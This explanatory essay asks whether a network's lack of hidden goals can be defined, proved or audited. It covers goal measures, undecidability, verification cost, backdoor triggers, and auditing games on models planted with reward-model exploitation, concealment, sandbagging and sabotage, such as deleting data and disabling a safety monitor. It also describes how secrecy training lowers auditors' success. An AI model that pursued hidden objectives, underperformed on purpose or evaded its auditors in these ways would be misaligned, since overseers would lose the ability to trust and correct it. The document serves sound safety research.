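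The theorem also covers a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so a single belief that never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues regard this interpretation of the doorstop as trivial. They suggest that the detective differs in being closely intertwined with the environment, but they don't define a measure of this. Like Dennett, they hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, even though the observer chooses the interpretation.

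### Desires as causes of action

Representationalists take literally the ordinary idea that a desire makes someone act. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, attribute the view to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. On this view, a mouse wants cheese only if some internal state represents getting cheese and combines with its beliefs to produce the right steps. So a system can have a goal that no observer has thought of.

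Representationalism also offers a way to choose between the two interpretations of the sniffing mouse. Dretske held that a state can represent something only if it carries information about that thing. Other theories require that a selection process favoured the state because it tracked that thing. If whiffs come mostly from the cheese's side, a positive tally carries the information that the cheese is probably on the right. A mouse that believes this and turns right is facing the cheese on purpose.

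However, these theories are least decisive in the cases where hidden objectives arise. In the mazes where the cheese was nearly always in the corner, a state that tracked the corner also tracked the cheese, and training would have favoured it for either reason. So neither the information the state carried nor its history of selection clearly determines whether it represents the corner or the cheese.

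Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes trained on its activations misjudged the contents of a square 1.7% of the time. The network did equally well on games that began with one of Othello's four possible opening moves when its training data had left out that opening. This is evidence of something like beliefs about the board, but a desire must also play a stable role in producing action.

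### Do language models want anything?

Interpretationists can answer this question without looking inside the model. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss the view that language models resemble photocopiers, which transmit what people have written but create no new content. They partly defend this view, since even new text can inherit its meaning from human originals. The view is harder to defend when a model uses a new name for a new thing, because the name can't inherit its meaning from a human original.

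The problem disappears if the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists may say it does, as long as attributing these attitudes to it explains its behaviour well. This is a modest claim, because on the interpretationist view even very simple creatures can have such attitudes, and having them doesn't require consciousness or intelligence.

Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that the behaviour of language models is organised enough to satisfy interpretationists. They answer one reason for doubt, that a model could only produce text, by arguing that a person confined to text could still have desires and that models now also operate software and robots. They also see a sign of planning, though not a decisive one, in experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts or rejects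 the offer. An early version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer if it had previously played the responder.

The more serious difficulty is instability, since a small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. The second is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the outputs. If the first reply is right, a safety proof must cover every agent that some prompt could create. If the second is right, the stable goal may itself be the kind of hidden objective that the proof is meant to exclude.

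Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is easier for representationalists to settle, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals, while the behavioural evidence is much more limited than for humans. They still find the existing evidence on beliefs and desires inconclusive. In the version of their paper published in 2026, they also mention the possibility that there is no determinate fact about how our concepts of mind apply to language models, but they don't pursue it.

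Researchers can assess a network's safety without settling this argument. An interpretationist who knew how a network would behave in every possible situation would know whether it would ever act against its users. A representationalist would also want to know what its internal states mean, which would help to predict its behaviour after further training. But neither side knows how the network would behave in untested situations or what its unexplained activations mean.

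### Is a goal relative in the way that velocity is?

A quantity can depend on a frame and still be exact. A passenger walking forward on a train travelling at 100 km/h might move at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. Similarly, the mouse that always steps right has a MEG of 0 for cheese and 0.69 for ending up on the right. Anyone who uses the same variables and environment will calculate the same numbers. Frame-dependence therefore doesn't rule out precise theorems about goals.

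But a simple rule converts a velocity measured in one frame to its value in any other. There is no such rule for goal-directedness, because a score for one set of variables may give no information about a variable outside that set.

The mouse in the earlier example can go to three squares, two of them with cheese, and always goes to the same cheese square. Suppose that square also has a switch that turns off a security camera. If the frame contains only the cheese, the mouse has a MEG of 0.41 for cheese, and a theorem that it has no other goal in this frame is true. If we add the camera to the frame, the mouse has a MEG of 1.10 for turning the camera off. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't cover goals involving the camera.

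### Can a proof cover every frame?

One response is to require that the network have no unintended goal in any frame. Similarly, Virgo and colleagues mention that one could remove the observer from their theory by studying every boundary between system and environment, every goal and every valid way of achieving it.

Without further limits, no deterministic network can meet the requirement of having no unintended goal in any frame. McGregor and colleagues proved that every deterministic policy is optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs, so every deterministic network has an unintended goal in some frame, and so does an inert object such as a doorstop.

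We could admit only frames that are simple to describe, or only interpretations in which the attributed beliefs change with the system's inputs. The second rule would exclude the doorstop. We could also require a minimum score before anything counts as a goal. But each restriction excludes some frames, and a hidden objective might be visible only in those.

A more promising approach is to fix the outcomes people care about and let the rest of the frame vary. For the mouse with the switch, a proof would cover every utility function of the camera's state and every reasonable boundary around the system. This approach doesn't make everything an agent, since a doorstop that has no effect on the camera still scores 0.

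The choice of boundaries still needs a limit, since a system that includes the camera's operator will be directed at the camera. A developer could check the network with every combination of the components it may use, such as a memory, a browser or a second model. Five optional components give 32 combinations. The proof would then hold for many boundaries at once, but it would cover only the outcomes that someone had listed.

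### Agency without a definition

Looking for a definition of agency may also be a mistake. "Agent" may be a cluster concept, like "game" or "healthy". Typical agents plan, persist after setbacks, adapt, represent outcomes and resist interference, but none of these features is essential. People can still apply such a concept to clear cases, just as biologists study living things without agreeing on a definition of life. On this view, there may be no answer to whether a thermostat is an agent.

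Some of the formal work fits this view. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as one of several notions of an agent, and don't claim that all agents are rational or have beliefs and goals. Rajcic and Søgaard propose using simulations to study features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms without first defining what a goal is.

A proof checker needs an exact rule for every case, so it can't work with a cluster concept. Developers could instead define each feature separately and try to prove that a network lacks the dangerous ones. Defining agency by the number of features would be unsafe. If agency required three of the five features above, a network that only persisted after setbacks and resisted interference wouldn't qualify, but it could still be very hard to stop.

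## Can the absence of a hidden goal be proved?

Even if researchers agreed on a definition of a goal that was exact enough for a proof checker, and a network had no unintended goal under that definition, they might still be unable to prove it. No method can answer such questions for every possible program. That result does not apply to a network with limited input, but checking one could take far longer than the age of the universe.

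### No method works for every program

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on which output a program gives for each input. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Having a MEG of at most 0.01 for turning off the camera is a non-trivial semantic property, because MEG depends only on the policy, and some policies are within that limit while others exceed it.

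The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can solve it. For any program P, one can build a mouse that runs one more step of P each time it moves. The mouse follows the cheese while P is running and heads for the camera's switch once P has stopped. An algorithm that could always tell in advance whether such a mouse will head for the switch would therefore also solve the halting problem.

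Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it performs a forbidden action. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. The program passed all the tests, which ran for up to a million steps.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe a more adversarial version. If a verifier worked for every program, someone could build a model that runs the verifier on the model's own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends Rice's theorem to agents that interact with an environment by treating the whole interaction history as the program's output.

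Pérez-Acle proves that watching a program will eventually expose any violation of a simple prohibition, but that no procedure can confirm every case of compliance. If the rule is that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, no procedure can confirm every violation either. When the output for one secret stops short of the output for another, the program may have leaked the secret, or it may just be slow to produce the rest.

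These results have two limits. First, they rule out a method that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular one. Programmers can prove that a particular sorting program always sorts correctly, even though no algorithm can decide this for every program. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems from components with proven properties, and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards.

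Second, Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that an algorithm can easily decide a structural property, such as whether a machine has at most 100 states. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, because that definition isn't semantic. A mouse that compares scores and a mouse that follows fixed rules can have the same policy, but only the first is an optimiser. Internal search may still be hard to detect, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever run a particular part of its own code.

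### Bounded networks and unbounded agents

Rice's theorem applies only to programs with no fixed limit on time or memory. A network of fixed size that accepts inputs of limited length and stores numbers with limited precision computes a finite function, so in principle one could check its output on every input.

Whether undecidability applies to transformers, the networks behind most language models, depends on the limits placed on them. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a transformer that can write an unlimited number of intermediate steps can simulate any computer. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove that if inputs can be arbitrarily long, no algorithm can decide for every transformer whether there is any input it accepts, even for transformers with only two attention layers. But Agarwal (2026)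 notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that this kind of undecidability doesn't apply to deployed language models with a fixed context window and finite precision. It may apply to an agent built from such a model if the agent can store unlimited notes or run other programs.

Melo and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by building systems that always stop. A single pass through an ordinary network always ends, and if the input has L bits, there are 2^L inputs to check. A network placed in a loop may never stop, unless a counter ends the loop after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues emphasise that guaranteeing a stop makes the system's alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned.

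They also suggest an easier safeguard than checking every input. A judge program examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This works for a rule about individual outputs, but a goal can usually be identified only from a pattern of outputs, so a single step to the right isn't enough to tell whether the mouse's goal is to be on the right.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checked exhaustively, but argues that this isn't enough for a system that modifies itself, because the proof would have to cover every finite configuration the system might turn into. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether its next modification will preserve a given safety property.

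This objection is weaker if the developers control the changes. They could freeze the network and its tools and need only one proof, or they could refuse any modification that doesn't come with its own proof. The second policy would block some harmless improvements. Gumbau Mezquita considers that such methods sacrifice generality, but many developers might accept that for a system they don't fully trust.

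### What it costs to check every input

A finite check can still be hopelessly long. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and accepts inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens. The number of possible inputs is

> 50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

A computer that had checked 10^30 inputs a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^48 by now. Checking every three-token input at a million a second would take about four years. There are about 2^78 possible five-token inputs, close to the 2^80 that Melo and colleagues suggest as a tractable scale.

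An algorithm can always decide whether a program obeys a rule that applies only to the program's first T steps. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is right about every program must take nearly T steps on at least one of them, which is about as long as running the program.

Neural networks have more structure than arbitrary programs, which can make it possible to check many inputs at once. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any given combination of active and inactive units, the network is a linear formula, and a standard algorithm can check all at once the inputs that produce that combination. However, a network with 300 units can have up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90.

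In 2017, Guy Katz and others proved that verifying simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such problems quickly. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any input makes a network output zero, even if the network takes a single number as input and its layers are only three units wide. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verifying one pass through a network four units wide is NP-complete, but that a network of the same width can simulate any computer if it runs repeatedly on its own output.

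Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove a stronger result for transformers in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. They consider transformers in which each position draws information from exactly one position at a time. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, and under standard assumptions no algorithm can do it in less than double exponential time. If "accept" stands for a forbidden action, this is the same as deciding whether a trigger exists.

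One reason is that the shortest trigger can be extremely long. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number n, but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 8, that is about 10^77 symbols. No real context window could hold such an input, so the result doesn't show that a model with a limited context is equally hard to check. Even so, Bergsträßer and colleagues consider transformers still largely beyond practical verification tools, though they report substantial progress on feed-forward networks, which pass information through their layers once and have no attention.

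Proving that a trigger is absent is also harder than proving that one exists. A single input that sets off the behaviour proves that a trigger exists, and anyone can confirm it by running the network, whereas a proof of absence must cover every input. Unless the classes of problems called NP and coNP are the same, which most researchers doubt, some networks have no trigger but also no short proof that they have none. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone training a network can plant behaviours that no efficient method can detect.

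These results all concern the worst case. Großmann (2026) uses them in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* to argue that alignment can't be guaranteed in general, but accepts that particular systems and properties may be easy to verify. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to defeat the checker, and concluded that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. A trained network is neither random nor designed to defeat a checker, so it isn't clear how hard a typical network would be to verify. The worst case matters more if the network has learned to hide a goal.

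### A trigger in one input in a million

Even someone who could calculate MEG exactly might overlook a dangerous goal, because the score is an average over situations. Suppose a network chooses between two actions, and on one input in a million, one of the actions turns off the camera. On every other input, neither action affects the camera. The network always turns the camera off when it can.

The ordinary inputs add nothing to the score for any goal about the camera, because the network can't affect the camera there. On the rare input, a choice between two actions adds at most log 2. The average is therefore

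> MEG ≤ 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 0.69 ≈ 0.0000007

The network turns off the camera at every opportunity, but its score for that goal is at most about 0.0000007 nats. The mouse that steps right 60% of the time, whatever it sees, scores nearly 30,000 times as much for the goal of ending up on the right. A tolerance strict enough to detect the camera goal would also reject a mouse that steps right 50.06% of the time.

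Measuring each input separately doesn't solve the problem, because it can't distinguish goals from side effects. In an environment that contains only the rare input, the network scores 0.69 for the camera, but so would a network that always left the camera on, since MEG treats consistent avoidance like consistent pursuit. On any single input, a network that always gives the same response scores 0.69 for every outcome that depends on its choice between two actions, including outcomes it brings about by accident. A claim about actions, such as "the network never turns off the camera", avoids both this problem and the problem with averaging, which hides the trigger, but it isn't a claim about the network's goals.

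### What a million clean tests would show

Testers can put a limit on how often a network misbehaves without defining its goals. Let p be the probability of a failure on a random input. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives

> p ≈ 3/n

If all n tests are clean, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, this upper limit is about 3 in 10,000. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean tests, and no number of tests brings it to zero.

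The calculation assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as deployment inputs, and that the network doesn't behave differently because it detects a test. It also assumes that the testers would recognise a failure, which is doubtful if the failure is one harmless-looking step towards a hidden goal.

Whether a limit of one in a million is good enough depends on how people use the system. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail 100 times a day. Großmann argues that rare failures can add up to a large risk, especially if one failure spreads to other systems. A trigger's rarity among ordinary inputs also offers no protection against an attacker who discovers it and sends it on purpose.

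*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes this as a difference between two kinds of evidence. Most AI research shows what a system can do and reports its average performance. Safety research has to show what nobody can make a system do, and to limit the worst outcome. On this view, if a system passes 999 of every 1,000 benchmark cases, safety researchers learn more from the one it fails than from its score. The formal statement of "no hidden objective" is a worst-case claim because it covers every environment in E, but random tests support only an average-case claim about the distribution they came from.

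### Where a proof of absence works

An auditor can check the statement completely in small decision problems. Suppose a mouse sees which side the cheese is on, whether a light is on and whether a bell is ringing, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The auditor wants to show that the mouse has no goal about which side it ends up on, even one that depends on the light or the bell. The hypothesis class contains every utility function of the mouse's final position, the light and the bell, so it is infinite.

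A mouse that always follows the cheese goes right in exactly half the situations for each combination of light and bell. A utility function in this class doesn't mention the cheese, so the prediction based on it must be the same whichever side the cheese is on. No such prediction can do better than ½. The mouse's MEG is therefore exactly 0 for every function in the class, which proves that the mouse has no goal in that class.

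Suppose a second mouse follows the cheese except when the light and the bell are both on, when it always goes right. Both are on a quarter of the time, and the goal "be on the right when both are on" predicts those steps perfectly. The second mouse scores 0.69 / 4 = 0.17, so a tolerance of 0.01 distinguishes it from the first. The search algorithm of MacDermott and colleagues gives only a lower bound when the utility function is unknown, but here we can compute the exact maximum from the whole table of situations.

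A computer can still quickly check all of the roughly 8.4 million situations that 23 yes-or-no signals produce. With 100 signals there are about 10^30, too many to check one by one, so an auditor would need a proof that uses the structure of the network.

Agarwal calls a verifier sound if it never certifies a bad system, complete if it never rejects a good one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that no verifier can have all three properties, although any two are possible. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Faster tools for larger networks compute upper and lower bounds for each unit from the bounds of the units before it. These bounds can be too loose. For example, if two units always have equal values between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a simple tool of this kind can only bound it between −1 and 1. The tool may therefore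 fail to certify a safe network, but it will never certify an unsafe one.

For a safety case, rejecting some good networks is the least harmful of the three failures, because developers can change a rejected network or train another that is easier to verify. Pérez-Acle similarly suggests that a gatekeeper doesn't need a verdict on every program if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse.

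Part of Agarwal's argument also applies only to tests of behaviour, not to proofs based on a network's weights. In one example, a system outputs 1 for every number above a threshold, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only for numbers between those two values, so a verifier that tests only other numbers can't tell them apart. Agarwal holds that this obstacle would remain however much computing power the verifier had, but a verifier that can read the program can look up the threshold.

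### Cheaper proofs and the missing specification

AI has greatly reduced the human work needed for some proofs of this kind. Experts once spent 20 person-years verifying an operating system kernel called seL4. In a project that Anthropic ran with Theorem on 123 software libraries, Claude wrote the proofs, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. One of these proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

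That proof covers every permitted input, as a proof about hidden objectives would have to. But a memory error already has an exact definition. A program makes one if, for example, it reads from an address outside the memory assigned to it, regardless of what anyone thinks the program is trying to do. To define a hidden objective as exactly, people would first have to choose the measure, the candidate goals, the environments and the tolerance.

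A better prover can't make these choices, and it can prove a badly chosen statement as easily as a good one. For example, if the environments include only mazes with the cheese in the corner, a prover could correctly establish that the corner-seeking mouse has no hidden objective.

Proofs that are easy to produce could still help researchers find a better specification. They could take a network they know to be faulty, such as that mouse, and use a prover to try to show that it has no hidden goal under a proposed definition. If the prover succeeded, they would know to change the definition, or the choices that went with it, before relying on it for a network they didn't understand.

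## What do audits of models with planted objectives show?

Researchers can't yet prove that a large language model has no hidden objective, but they can measure how often auditors find one that was planted. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a known objective, and auditors who haven't been told the objective try to discover it.

Anthropic played such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The model's planted objective was to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Reward models are programs that stand in for human raters and score a language model's answers during training.

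Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films, encourage people to vote or give numbers with unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and finally not to reveal the objective when questioned. The documents had already given it a reason for secrecy, because one of the biases was a very low score for any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

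*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model in the original game found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that some teams succeeded by inspecting features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into parts that people can label.

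Marks and colleagues also learned about the model's biases by taking it out of its role as an assistant. When they had it write the user's next message, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person text about an assistant with strange habits. An auditor who draws 100 samples at the first rate has a 70% chance of getting at least one revealing sample, while 20 samples at the second rate give a 91% chance.

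Neither method worked on the replicated model, where both rates fell almost to zero after the training in secrecy. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that became active wherever the replicated model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or adding a decimal place. This suggests that one mechanism underlies many different habits. But they already knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't know.

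### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested language models as auditors instead. A single agent solved the original game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools read the model's internals and searched its training data. The researchers acknowledge that they had also used this game to develop the agent, so the figures may be too favourable.

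AuditBench extends the method to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also included confessions as examples of what to avoid.

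The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the ten guesses matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, many prompts at once | 58.0% |
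| Writing the user's messages, many prompts at once | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer the auditor has begun, many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Shifting the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools use a second model to generate many varied prompts. Without the second model, they did no better than chat alone. Some tools made the audits worse by distracting the auditor. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time on those.

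The way a model was trained mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the weaker secrecy method, but only 22.2% on models trained with conversations and the stronger method. On this harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read the model's internals helped the auditor on the easiest group, but on average they slightly lowered its success rate in every group given the stronger secrecy training.

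In a newer approach, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it learned in later training. With this add-on, the AuditBench auditor succeeded in 59% of runs. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, also trained the add-on on blends of models, which raised the rate of correct self-reports on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

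With Shenoy and colleagues' add-on, the model in the replicated reward-model game disclosed 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without the add-on. It never disclosed the objective that connected the biases, which was to get high scores from reward models.

### False alarms on clean models

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because an auditor who calls every model dangerous will flag every model that has a hidden objective. Two auditing games included models without planted objectives to measure false alarms, and they had opposite results.

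In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute planted a behaviour instead of a goal by making models deliberately underperform on tests. The auditors received five models, two of which underperformed. The other three were clean but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had flagged all three clean models and missed one of the two underperformers, so they had classified only one model correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the underperformers' full ability, but it sometimes improved the clean models too.

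The auditor did much better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic. Three versions of Claude had learned to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and two versions were benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human researcher identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured it.

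The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, so they were much easier to catch than a model that had learned to hide its objective. The samples were also very small. An audit that detects only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 78% of benign models would still clear both about 5% of the time.

### What counted as an objective?

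None of these auditing games used a formal definition of a goal for scoring. In AuditBench, an objective is in effect whatever the researchers wrote in a one-sentence description, and the auditor succeeds by writing something close enough to it. The descriptions include a secret wish for users to become emotionally attached and a tendency to get more cheerful as a conversation goes on, which most people would call a habit rather than a goal.

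The reward-model game comes closer to testing for a goal. The researchers did not train the model to exploit five of the biases, so it had only read about them. The replicated model exploited these five too, which separately learned habits would not explain. Kenton and colleagues' causal definition similarly attributes a goal to a system that acts differently when it learns that different actions work. The test doesn't establish that the model internally searches for high-scoring answers, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition would require.

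The auditors didn't need a formal definition because they only had to name the right objective, and someone else already knew what it was. But it isn't always clear what counts as finding an objective. An auditor who lists 16 biases that the reward-model sycophant exploits has described much of its behavior, but might not expect it to exploit a new bias it reads about, while an auditor who knows its objective would.

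To show that a model has no hidden objective, an auditor must rule out every description that would count as one. Finding a good candidate isn't enough, and an informal list of examples doesn't determine which descriptions count.

### If the audit finds something

Researchers can check a guess in an auditing game against the behaviour they planted, but a finding about any other model is a hypothesis that still needs testing. The AuditBench auditor always makes ten guesses about a model with one planted behaviour, so a successful run may include nine wrong guesses.

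A transcript can easily confirm that a model is capable of an act, but it is harder to show that the act served an objective. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs disabled a safety monitor that it was asked to repair, so it is capable of doing that, whatever its goal. One of their benign models gave a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor, and the auditor could not find further clear cases of sabotage.

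False alarms matter more when hidden objectives are rare. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and an audit detects 58% of these models, the rate for the best tool in AuditBench. If the audit also flags one in ten clean models, it correctly flags 5.8% of all models and wrongly flags 9%, so only 39% of the flagged models have a hidden objective.

### If the audit finds nothing

Now suppose that auditors check every guess and never confirm a wrong one. If d is the detection rate and one model in ten has a hidden objective, Bayes' rule gives

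> P(objective | nothing found) = 0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

The probability falls from 10% to 4.5% if d = 0.58, but only to 8.0% if d = 0.222, the average for the hardest group of models in AuditBench. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of model they are auditing can't tell which figure applies.

Repeating the audit may not help much. If every run had an independent 58% chance of finding the hidden objective, a second failure would lower the probability that the model has one from 4.5% to 1.9%. But if the auditor always finds the objective in 58% of affected models and never in the rest, a second failure would leave the probability at 4.5%. The real results lie somewhere in between. Using chat alone, the AuditBench auditor recognised a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one model it recognised opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16.

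The outcome can also depend on details of the set-up that seem minor, so a model that looks clean in one audit could look bad in another. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri on models with no planted behaviour and measured how much they cheated on impossible coding tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. For one combination of auditor and model, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the model's behaviour on a related test. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the paper that introduced that test had most of the same effect. For another combination, adding a real codebase meant to make the scenarios more realistic lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

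Audits sometimes fail because the model barely shows the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models, of which only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Detection rates that include weakly planted behaviours may understate how well a method finds strong ones.

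### Are planted objectives easier to find than natural ones?

All these rates are for objectives that were planted deliberately, and the rates for objectives that arise by accident could be higher or lower. Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason to expect accidental objectives to be harder to find. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, easily interpreted part of its internal representations, whereas a goal that emerged over all of training might be spread more widely.

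Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the training method used to plant a quirk affects how easily the quirk can be identified. They used seven methods to give small language models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. They then tried to identify the quirks from the models' internals. Quirks were usually among the hardest to identify in models trained with the most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the model's ordinary training data.

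Quirks were also hard to identify in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations, the success rate was 41.1% for directly trained models and 16.3% for imitators. The tools worked best when auditors could compare a model with a version from before it learned the quirk, but such a version often doesn't exist for the most advanced models.

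Other evidence suggests instead that a natural objective in an undamaged model might be easier to read than a planted one. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities, and that this damage can hide the behaviour from some tools. Across 19 models, the logit lens, a method that translates activations into words, tended to show the planted behaviour more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

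Taylor and colleagues also think their models may have been unusually hard to catch, because they had learned to underperform directly, without having to reason about it. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the same game, predicts that a genuinely deceptive model would have to work out when to underperform, which might give it away. But Taylor and colleagues add that such a model could adapt to the auditors' methods.

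Researchers have mainly responded to this uncertainty by proposing more varied test models. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways, since nobody knows which way best imitates future systems. Szablewski and colleagues want test sets to include imitators, and Wang and colleagues propose blending each planted model with its original to undo some of the damage. These measures show how widely detection rates vary, but not where the rates for natural objectives fall in that range. Measuring that directly would require models with hidden objectives that nobody planted, and researchers could include only those whose objectives somebody had already found.

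## Can training rule out hidden goals without a definition of them?

Audits examine a model after training, and nobody knows how often they miss objectives that arose by accident. Another strategy is to design training that rarely produces a harmful model, and to prove a limit on how often it does. Such a proof needs a definition of harm but not of a goal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is pursuing this strategy at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system named Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then gave a formal argument that training is unlikely to make Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, dangerous.

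### Predicting agents without being one

The Predictor assigns probabilities to statements. It should be able to forecast what a fraudster will do without wanting to defraud anyone, just as a weather model can forecast a storm without wanting one. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. An ordinary classifier has no such preference, but it would if its designers artificially gave one class double weight.

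Bengio and colleagues blame unintended goals on two features of current training. Language models learn to imitate text by people, who have goals, and then receive rewards for how their answers affect human raters. The Scientist AI design tries to remove both.

To avoid imitation, contextualisation turns each text into a record of who claimed what. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The record shows only that the company said so on a certain date, and whether the product is safe is a separate question. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements count as facts.

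Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company's product has a 50% chance of being safe. The company would call it safe 99% of the time if it were and 90% of the time if it weren't, so its statement raises the probability of safety only to 52%. An independent laboratory would call a safe product safe 95% of the time and an unsafe one safe 10% of the time. If the laboratory also calls the product safe, the probability rises to 91%. A model that merely imitated text would learn that companies call their products safe.

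The result of such a calculation over all the data is the Bayesian posterior:

> P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

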